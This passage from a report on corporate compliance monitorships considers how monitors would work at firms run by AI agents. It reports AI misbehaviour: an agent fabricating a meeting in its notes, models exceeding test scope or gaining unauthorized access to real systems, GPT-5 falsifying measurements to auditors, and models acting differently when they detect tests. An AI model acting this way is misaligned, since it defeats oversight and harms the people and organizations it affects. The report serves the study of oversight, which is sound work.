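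The researchers suggest that monitored companies become more cautious and that managers drop their commitment to compliance because it gets in the way of profitable risks. This explanation is possible, but all three results are only marginally significant. Companies with monitors also had larger penalties and more severe scandals, either of which could lead a company to cut research.

### Counting repeat offenders

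For a long time, the Justice Department could not say whether its agreements worked. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) examined 152 agreements going back to 1993 and found that the department had no performance measures for them. It suggested tracking whether companies repeated the crime during or after an agreement. It also suggested tracking whether they carried out the agreement's terms, which the auditors thought could serve as a proxy for reform. The department agreed to develop measures, but it does not appear to publish rates of repeat offending or compliance with the terms.

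The second measure is easier to collect but much less informative, since Siemens and HSBC would both have scored perfectly.

*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists 38 companies that signed a deferred or non-prosecution agreement and later faced another federal criminal case. These companies held 78 of the 535 agreements signed between 1992 and mid-2019, or 15 percent. Of all the companies with agreements, only seven suffered consequences for breaking one, and prosecutors pursued charges against three of those seven.

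The 15 percent is the share of agreements signed by repeat offenders, not the share of companies that offended again. If each of the other 457 agreements belonged to a different company, there were 495 companies and about 8 percent of them faced a second case. This figure is also crude, because companies that signed in 2018 had hardly any time to reoffend.

It also includes cases that are not relapses. HSBC signed its second agreement five weeks after the first expired, but the currency trades at issue took place in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement. Transocean, the drilling company, signed an agreement over bribery in November 2010 and pleaded guilty to a pollution offense in 2013, but that offense was the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010.

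Public Citizen counts twelve companies that faced a new case before an earlier agreement ended. For five of these companies, at least one agreement came from a program for Swiss banks that suspected they had committed tax offenses involving American clients. Crédit Agricole, for instance, signed an agreement over sanctions in October 2015, and its Swiss subsidiary signed another over tax two months later. The first agreement had barely begun by then, so the second doesn't show that an attempt at reform had failed.

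Some of the cases are real relapses. Noble, another drilling company, committed environmental crimes in 2012 while bound by a 2010 agreement over foreign bribery, though the second crime was of a different kind from the first. Prosecutors brought the case only in 2014, after the agreement had ended. The list also leaves out offenses that nobody detected or that ended in a civil settlement, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 8 percent. Because the figure covers agreements both with and without monitors, it doesn't measure the effect of having a monitor.

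All but two of the 38 companies on the list have appeared among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. A bank with 200,000 employees has more chances to commit a crime than a firm with 200, even if its staff are equally honest. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, also found that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but receive smaller fines. It found that repeat offending by public companies was rising, along with consumer complaints, whistleblower complaints and banks' reports of suspicious activity. These three counts can rise because reporting gets easier or more rewarding, so they are weak evidence of more crime.

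### Settlements compared with convictions

Other studies examine whether companies do better after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement than after a conviction or prosecution. Most monitors are imposed through such agreements, but these studies do not isolate the monitors' effect.

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared such agreements with guilty pleas. Companies that made agreements had less later misconduct of the kinds that the Justice Department and the SEC punish, but more violations of other regulations. One possible explanation is that these companies concentrate on preventing the offenses that could revive their old charges. Another is that prosecutors hesitate to bring a second case against a company they have already decided to spare, which would reduce recorded crime without reducing actual crime.

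De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, looked at economic harm instead. They compared 109 companies that had signed agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, market-adjusted shareholder returns were 21.4 percentage points lower for the companies with agreements than for the prosecuted companies. Sales growth was 11.2 points lower, and growth in employee numbers was 11 points lower.

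If agreements caused these losses, that would undermine the official reason for using them. But prosecutors offer agreements to companies they think a conviction would badly damage, so those companies may have been more fragile from the start. The figures, which come from a preliminary version of the paper, are a good reason to question the claim that agreements protect bystanders, but they don't show that convictions would have done less harm.

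Few studies look specifically at monitors. Gallo and colleagues cite only two earlier papers on when authorities impose monitors and with what consequences, one by Files, Martin and Sun and the other by Amiram, Goncharov and Marangoni. Both were unpublished at the time. No large study since 2023 seems to have repeated Gallo and colleagues' analysis with newer data. In February 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* still treated whether monitors can bring lasting change as an open question.

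### Why there is no reliable rate

None of the ten reforms in the table is known to have reduced misconduct for good, but few are known to have failed. At Siemens and Volkswagen, parts of the new compliance program outlasted the monitor. At Bristol-Myers and Carnival, later events exposed problems that oversight had missed or left unsolved. The evidence on the other six is too recent, too secret or too mixed up with continuing oversight to support a judgment. The ten cases are not a random sample, so even clear results for all of them would not show how often reforms last under monitorships in general.

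The large study cannot show how often reforms last either, because it estimates an average difference in violations. An average of zero after the monitor leaves could mean that no company reformed, or that half improved and half got worse.

The rate at which companies reoffend is hard to measure. *Recidivist Organizational Offenders and the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) points out that companies can resolve charges through agreements that leave no conviction on their record, so a search of convictions misses these cases. Companies also merge, as at least 41 in the Gallo study did, and researchers must then decide whether a crime at a newly bought subsidiary counts as a repeat offense.

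There are also few cases to study. If 30 percent of companies without a monitor committed another serious offense within five years, and monitors cut that to 20 percent, a study would need about 290 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Agreements with listed companies required only 59 monitors in nineteen years. Researchers could learn more from those companies by measuring misconduct directly, for instance by testing random payments five years after the monitor left, but a company no longer under an agreement has little reason to give them access.

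## Monitoring a firm run by AI: what carries over

In an AI-run firm, AI systems make most operating decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire, while humans set the goals and hold legal authority. There seems to be no public record of a compliance monitor at such a firm. But a few experimental shops nearly fit this definition, and since October 2026 outside evaluators have been working inside a company that builds AI models.

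### Shops run by AI agents

In spring 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one failed reform. An employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up almost all the customers. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

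In a second phase, the company used newer models and better tools and added another AI agent as chief executive. According to the report on that phase, also called *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the new chief executive approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A monitor who counted only discounts would have recorded a large improvement and missed the rise in refunds, which give up the whole price.

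Andon Labs has since given AI agents more authority. It opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and gave Luna, the agent in charge, $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, dismisses the store as a marketing tool for the company. Andon Labs also gave another agent a budget and operating authority over a Stockholm café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

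Andon Market arguably meets the definition of an AI-run firm, though people still step in. In August its AI manager, Luna, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it, according to conversation logs described in Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up its own rules and reassess the worker. People then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the staff. The shop had not made a profit, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

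### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing counterparts to monitors are outside evaluators working inside the companies that develop the models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The company can, however, require redactions.

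Redactions can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to hand over the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

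OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is examining whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use.
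- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It can test versions of the model saved along the way.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests of its models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access.
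- **Goodfire** analyzes the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

Publication rights differ too. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not of findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

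Unlike a monitor, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Working unpaid gives these evaluators one less reason to be lenient. They can also tell the public more than most monitors can. But they depend on the developer's continued consent, and their reports don't go to a prosecutor or judge who can punish a company for refusing access, as Judge Seitz could punish Carnival.

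The evaluators are examining AI models inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which humans still run, but much of what they study would also matter at a firm run by AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. A monitor at an AI-run firm would similarly need to know who can change the agents' instructions and what happens after an alarm.

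### How a monitor's tools would change

| Tool | At a human-run company | At an AI-run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Files that staff created and kept | Automatic logs of messages, purchases and other actions |
| Transaction testing | A sample of payments or claims | Potentially every decision |
| Interviews | Staff explain past decisions from memory | The monitor reruns decisions with changed facts |
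| Culture survey | Employees describe what managers reward | The monitor tests many situations and inspects the model |
| Root-cause analysis | Investigators infer what led to the misconduct | The monitor changes one instruction, target or memory at a time |

Siemens managers put payment approvals on removable sticky notes, and Ericsson kept contracts in locked basement cabinets. An AI agent's actions, by contrast, pass through software that can record all of them, along with the information the agent had when it acted. The monitor of an AI purchasing firm could use a program to check all 100,000 orders from a year and then read the suspicious ones, instead of sampling 60 files.

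The software must make these records automatically, because an agent's own notes can be false. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius's notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Even automatic records omit anything the firm's owners arrange by telephone, and whoever controls the storage could delete entries. To guard against deletion, a monitor would want the firm to send a copy of each record to an outside server as the action happens.

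A monitor can replay an AI agent's decision many times, restoring the original information and changing a single fact. This has no real counterpart in a human company, because a manager who approved a suspicious supplier cannot forget the investigation and decide again. Suppose the agent approves an unvetted supplier in 4 of 200 replays when it is ahead of its savings target and in 50 of 200 when it is behind. The target is then a likely cause of the violations. Investigators at Bristol-Myers Squibb could only infer such a cause from interviews and records.

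For an accurate replay, the monitor needs the same version of the model and saved records of its instructions, its memory, and the replies it received from other systems. The monitor must also run the replay many times, because a model can give different answers to the same request. The agent might also recognize a replay as a test and behave differently.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

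Inspecting the model itself could reveal tendencies that its past decisions do not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers gave a language model a secret objective, and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. The first team trained the language model on invented documents about flaws in this scoring, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws, even where this made the answer worse for the user. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

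The four auditing teams had three days and knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. Three teams could search the model's training data and examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The successful teams combined behavioral tests and searches of the training data with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret.

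This favors giving monitors more than a chance to question the model, but one team's failure is little evidence of how much each kind of access helps. The other teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The data also included documents describing the scoring flaws. An AI-run firm may have developed a bad habit without leaving such obvious evidence, and its monitor may not know there is anything to find.

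Access would also be harder to arrange. Andon Market runs on a model that belongs to Anthropic, so a monitor appointed to the shop could read the shop's logs but would need Anthropic's help to inspect the model's weights. The settlement would have to include Anthropic or require the shop to use a model that the monitor could inspect.

### Testing whether an order took hold

Suppose a settlement requires a purchasing firm run by AI to stop buying from brokers who will not name their owners. The firm changes its agents' instructions. Over the next few months, the monitor examines random samples of 400 purchasing decisions made during announced audits and 400 made at other times. The agents broke the rule in 2 of the decisions made during audits (0.5 percent) and 14 of those made at other times (3.5 percent).

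To see whether chance could explain the gap of 3 percentage points, the monitor first pools the results. There were 16 breaches in 800 decisions, or 2 percent. If audits made no difference, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be:

√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99 percentage points

The observed gap is therefore about three standard errors. With so few breaches, a simpler check is useful. If audits had no effect, each of the 16 breaches would be equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, would then occur about 4 times in 1,000.

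Announced audits therefore greatly understate this firm's breaches. If it makes 10,000 purchases a year outside audits, the audit results would predict 50 breaches, while the other sample would predict 350. The order may still have achieved a lot, since a rate of 3.5 percent would be a large drop if the agents had used these brokers for 20 percent of purchases before the settlement. The monitor should also check whether the same brokers now sell to the firm through resellers, and should repeat the test months later, since Claudius's promise to end discounts lasted only days.

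The calculation assumes that the breaches are independent, but one mistaken note in a shared memory could cause several of them. If breaches always came in pairs, there would be only eight separate events, and the gap would shrink to about two standard errors. The monitor should read the 16 cases to see whether they share a cause.

The gap also has several possible causes. Agents might behave more carefully when they see an audit notice, a human manager might tighten the agents' instructions beforehand, or the firm might need fewer brokers in audit weeks. The monitor can address the last possibility by choosing the audit weeks at random. To test the first, the monitor can replay the 400 unannounced decisions with an audit notice added and everything else unchanged. If breaches fall sharply, the notice alone is enough to change the agents' behavior.

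### Replacing the model

An AI-run firm can replace the model behind its agents much faster than a company can replace its leaders, and it can also retrain the existing model. But the old targets and habits may remain, as they may under new executives.

Project Vend is a small example. Anthropic moved Claudius, the AI agent running a shop, from one Claude model to two successors and changed its tools and instructions. The shop did better, but the agent's "eagerness to please" remained. Anthropic suspects that this eagerness came from training to be helpful, which all three models shared. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, but it had many of the same blind spots because both used the same underlying model. Until an employee warned them, both were ready to sign an onion contract that US law prohibits. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering customers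 helped more than adding the chief executive.

At the purchasing firm, a new model could inherit the causes of the breaches in several ways:

- The stored memory may contain a note that a banned broker is reliable.
- The instructions may still reward the lowest price above everything else.
- The purchasing software may list the broker as the default supplier.
- A warehouse agent that still runs on the old model may keep requesting the broker's goods.

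Wiping the memory is only a partial fix, because it can also erase the reforms. Luna's attendance policy was in its memory, and the shop's problem arose because the agent did not consult the policy.

A monitor could find out what replacing an AI's model or memory would achieve before the firm does it. The monitor could replay, say, 2,000 past decisions with each combination of model and memory and count the breaches.

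| | Old memory | Corrected memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 16 |
| New model | 62 | 10 |

With the old memory, the new model does only slightly better than the old one, and the difference could easily be chance. Correcting the memory removes most of the breaches with either model. A board could not run this experiment on a chief executive, because it cannot replace a person's memory.

A successor can also acquire its predecessor's traits through training. Developers often train one model on another's output, and a firm might train a new purchasing model on the old one's decisions. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that this can transmit traits even when the output seems unrelated to them. They prompted a "teacher" model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its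 favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students trained on a normal model's numbers.

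The effect depended on the student and teacher starting from the same base model or closely matched ones, and it generally did not occur between unrelated models. The paper gives a mathematical reason: if two models start with the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output tends to pull the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. The effect also did not occur when the researchers showed the student the numbers in a prompt instead of training it on them.

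So if the purchasing firm deletes every order involving a banned broker and trains a successor on the rest, the old preference could still survive when both models share a base. The students in the experiments learned only from a teacher's output, so the effect may be weaker when a firm mixes in other data. Choosing an unrelated base model would largely prevent this, but the new model could still copy any bad purchases left in the records. The monitor should find out which model produced the training data and whether it shares a base with the successor, then rerun the purchasing test on the new model.

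## Monitoring a firm run by AI: where the corporate model fails

Complete logs and replayed decisions would help a monitor at an AI-run firm, but monitorship also relies on assumptions about how companies and their staff behave. Some of these may not hold when AI systems make the decisions. Controlled experiments support some of these concerns, while others rest on argument alone.

| What monitorship assumes | Why an AI-run firm may differ | Basis for the doubt |
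|---|---|---|
| The company fears prosecution | An AI manager has no career or freedom to lose, and perhaps no human knew of the crime | Legal argument and a few real incidents |
| Conduct under inspection resembles ordinary conduct | Models can often tell a test from real work | Experiments |
| Some insiders will talk | Copies of one model may all make the same choice | Mostly argument |
| The monitor is independent | The monitor may need the developer's own AI to read the records | Argument and one narrow experiment |
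| Yearly reviews keep pace with change | Developers release new models every few weeks or months | Release dates |
| One certification is enough | A new model or new evidence can undermine it | Argument and one developer's revised risk rating |

### What an AI manager stands to lose

Unlike a human manager, an AI manager that approves a bribe does not risk prison or the loss of a career. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in government that merely do what their principals want would lack the fear of imprisonment, the dislike of litigation and the personal morality that restrain human officials. A private firm run by AI can still lose money, and its owners can still face charges for what they ordered, but the threat of prosecution affects the AI manager only through the goals the owners set.

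*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for a loyal agent that breaks the law when doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. Such an agent would avoid offenses that are easy to detect and trace, because its principal might be held liable for them. Like the firm in Arlen and Kahan's arithmetic, it weighs the expected fine against the gain. A monitor can therefore deter this agent, but only if the agent expects the monitor to notice its offenses.

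It is harder to say whom the law can punish when no human knew about the misconduct. Suppose the owners tell an AI purchasing agent to cut costs, and it bribes a port official through a broker. An employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was a civil wrong, so a court would first have to find that the AI's conduct was wrongful. Many crimes also require intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that this requirement is not straightforward to apply to AI systems.

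In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had not approved those actions, so a prosecutor would struggle to find a human who intended them.

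*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. In high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for government and are unsure about other uses.

At a Cambridge workshop in August 2025, some critics of the proposal feared that duties for AI would draw attention away from its developers. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair judgment might require a lawyer, an appeal or a defense. The workshop report accepts that some rights would be necessary. Participants also disagreed about whether ordinary liability would be enough for private firms. Skeptics pointed out that insurers would pay many of the claims, so liability would make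 AI safer only if insurers could price or reduce the risk, which they seem to have failed to do in cybersecurity.

The best reply is that the law need not always find a guilty mind. Arlen and Kahan's option of punishing weak compliance itself would cover owners who gave an agent a budget without adequate controls, whether or not they knew about the bribe. The workshop also discussed a standard that a monitor could measure, under which an AI acts unreasonably if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same work.

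Where the law does require intent, most participants favored some version of attributing to an AI the mental state that best explains its behavior. Replayed decisions would be useful evidence. If an agent uses a banned broker only when it sees no sign of a check, concealment explains this better than a mistake does. A model's internal activity might also help. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions for a user, Anthropic's analysis of that activity indicated that the model was aware it was transgressing. Whether a court would accept such evidence is still unsettled.

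### Telling a test from real work

Volkswagen's software recognized the official driving cycle, and Carnival's crews knew when auditors were coming. Researchers call an AI model's ability to recognize when it is being tested "evaluation awareness." They usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. The standard score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly scores 1.

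*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise a test, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). That study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with software tools. Most decisions in an AI-run firm are made during tasks like these.

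Li and colleagues tested twelve newer models on 746 transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 2025 figures, because the two studies used different transcripts and questions. They also found that the score depended partly on which model had written the real transcripts. The study measured what models can do when asked, so it doesn't show whether they check for tests unprompted or act on the answer.

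If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being audited, even imperfect recognition can badly distort an audit. Suppose a purchasing agent recognizes 80 percent of audits and mistakes 20 percent of ordinary purchases for audits, which corresponds to a score of about 0.88 under standard assumptions. It breaks a rule in 5 percent of the decisions it thinks are real and never when it thinks it is being audited. The monitor would find breaches in 1 percent of audited decisions (20 percent of 5 percent), but the rate in ordinary business would be 4 percent (80 percent of 5 percent).

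There is some evidence that recent models behave differently when told they are being tested. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. A monitor who replays decisions with an audit notice added would be running much the same experiment. The work, which peralice calls tentative, covers a single task and a single added sentence, chosen because that change to the prompt had been the most revealing in earlier tests.

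Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. An AI judge reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, along with readings of the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards, the judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. A monitor would need that estimate to correct an audit result.

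A monitor cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about being tested is not evidence that it is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied internally distinguished tests from real use. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A compliance monitor in that position should likewise refuse to certify.

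Awareness of being tested does not always improve a model's behavior, either. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. OpenAI adds that a model may correctly recognize an alignment test and still misjudge which behavior the graders want. A monitor therefore cannot assume that audits always make the firm look better than it is.

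Models may also reason about how their actions could affect later behavior through training. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) recounts Apollo Research's October 2026 report that the model GLM-5.3 sometimes did this unprompted. If a settlement requires a firm to retrain its agents, their good behavior during retraining might partly reflect this kind of reasoning.

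The strongest reply is that a monitor at an operating firm does not depend on artificial tests. Evaluators who examine a model before release have to invent situations for it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found a limit to how realistic these can be, because some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use, so the task itself can show the model that it is being tested. A monitor can instead draw a random sample of last month's purchases, which the agents made without knowing which ones anyone would check. This works well for common violations but poorly for rare ones, since few ordinary purchases offer a chance to commit a major fraud.

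Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest the reverse, making real work look like a test so that a model can never be sure that nobody is watching. This is only a proposal so far. The four incidents are a reason for caution, because an agent that doubts that its orders are real might take less care with them.

Cam suggests keeping details of tests and oversight out of models' training data, a proposal also based mainly on argument. This conflicts with publishing monitors' reports, because future models could learn from them. One compromise would be to follow New York's regulator in the Standard Chartered case, which announced the fault in the bank's software but not the detection rules.

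### Copies that may all stay silent

An engineer's photographs exposed the dumping at Princess, and former employees brought the case against Oglethorpe. Employees differ in their consciences, fears and grievances, so when many of them know about misconduct, at least one is likely to report it. If 20 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the 20 were instead copies of one model that all responded to the fraud in the same way, the chance would stay at 5 percent.

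Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they see different information and can respond differently to the same facts. The argument depends on how similar the copies are and doesn't require them to conspire. The AI chief executive at Anthropic's experimental shop, for instance, shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

Loyalty between versions is more speculative. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes take later versions into account when they act, and in some cases call them their future selves. This does not show that one copy would cover up another's violation. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones. If so, a tendency to report violations or to stay silent about them could survive a change of model.

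A monitor cannot safely replace a whistleblower by questioning the agents. In 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. It deceived less often than the earlier model o3, and the goals in its instructions had a large effect on its behavior. Newer models may behave differently, but a monitor should still check what goals the agents were given before relying on their answers.

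Similarity between copies can also help. If a developer trains a model to report violations reliably, nearly every copy should do so, which no company can achieve with its staff. A monitor could check this in advance by showing several hundred copies staged evidence of fraud and counting how many report it, though some might recognize the test. A firm could also restore some diversity by having another developer's model review its agents' decisions. A settlement could give the people still around the firm, including warehouse workers, suppliers and customers, a direct line to the monitor and protection from retaliation.

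### Reading the records with the developer's own AI

The logs of a large AI-run firm would be far too long for people to read. Anthropic's search for incidents like the four described above shows the scale. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found the fourth, from January, in August 2026 while assembling material for METR. It was in a set of relevant transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude's review found nothing else as serious. At one minute each, reading those 9.2 million would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work.

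A monitor of a firm run by AI would have to use AI too, and the model best able to understand the firm's agents might come from the same developer. Anthropic already has Claude comment on risks that Claude itself may pose. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment.

One danger is favoritism. Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the results, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, while the bias of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about open favoritism in the latter two models, but the test does not measure whether reviewer and agent share a blind spot, which would lead the reviewer to approve a bad decision without favoring anyone.

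A monitor can test an AI reviewer for blind spots without trusting it. The monitor could plant 100 known violations in the logs, count how many the AI finds, and repeat the test with another developer's model. People could also read a random sample of the records that the AI cleared. If they read 3,000 and found no violations, the monitor could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. But among 9.2 million records, there could still be up to about 9,200 violations, so this check suits common problems better than rare ones.

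The developer's control over information also threatens independence. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Volkswagen could also comment on its auditor's drafts, but the auditor decided what to change. A settlement with an AI-run firm could give its monitor the same final say over reports, along with a separate copy of the logs.

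### New models between annual reviews

Siemens's monitor reported once a year, which was reasonable for a company whose managers and procedures changed slowly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 in November. A firm that adopted each one would have changed its model five times in about seven months.

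Outside reviews can happen more often than once a year, but they are then narrower. METR tested Mythos 5.1 over ten business days, on a small number of tasks. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, but it published them on 9 November, after a broader assessment based on much more internal information.

Developers save time by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (24 July 2026) noted that the model had no new worrying traits and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. A monitor could do the same and concentrate on what had changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thinks such judgments are usually right but doubts that, for biological risk, step-by-step comparison would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden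 changes with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

Such comparisons can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose a firm's agents break a rule in 1 percent of decisions, and each of six successive models adds half a percentage point to the rate. With 400 decisions per model, the monitor could not distinguish 1 percent from 1.5 percent, because the gap is well under one standard error. Each new model would pass when compared with the last, yet the rate would reach 4 percent. Comparing the sixth model with the original would show a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The monitor should therefore keep the first results and compare every later model with them.

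A comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents six days after the Opus 5 document. By 1 September it had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the new rating about three weeks later.

### When a certification should lapse

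The monitors at Siemens and Volkswagen certified compliance programs that would change only gradually. At an AI-run firm, a certification should name the exact system the monitor tested, including the model version, instructions, memory, tools and spending limits. It would cover only that system. This is an argument by analogy with the EPA's certificates for new car models. Several events should trigger a fresh review:

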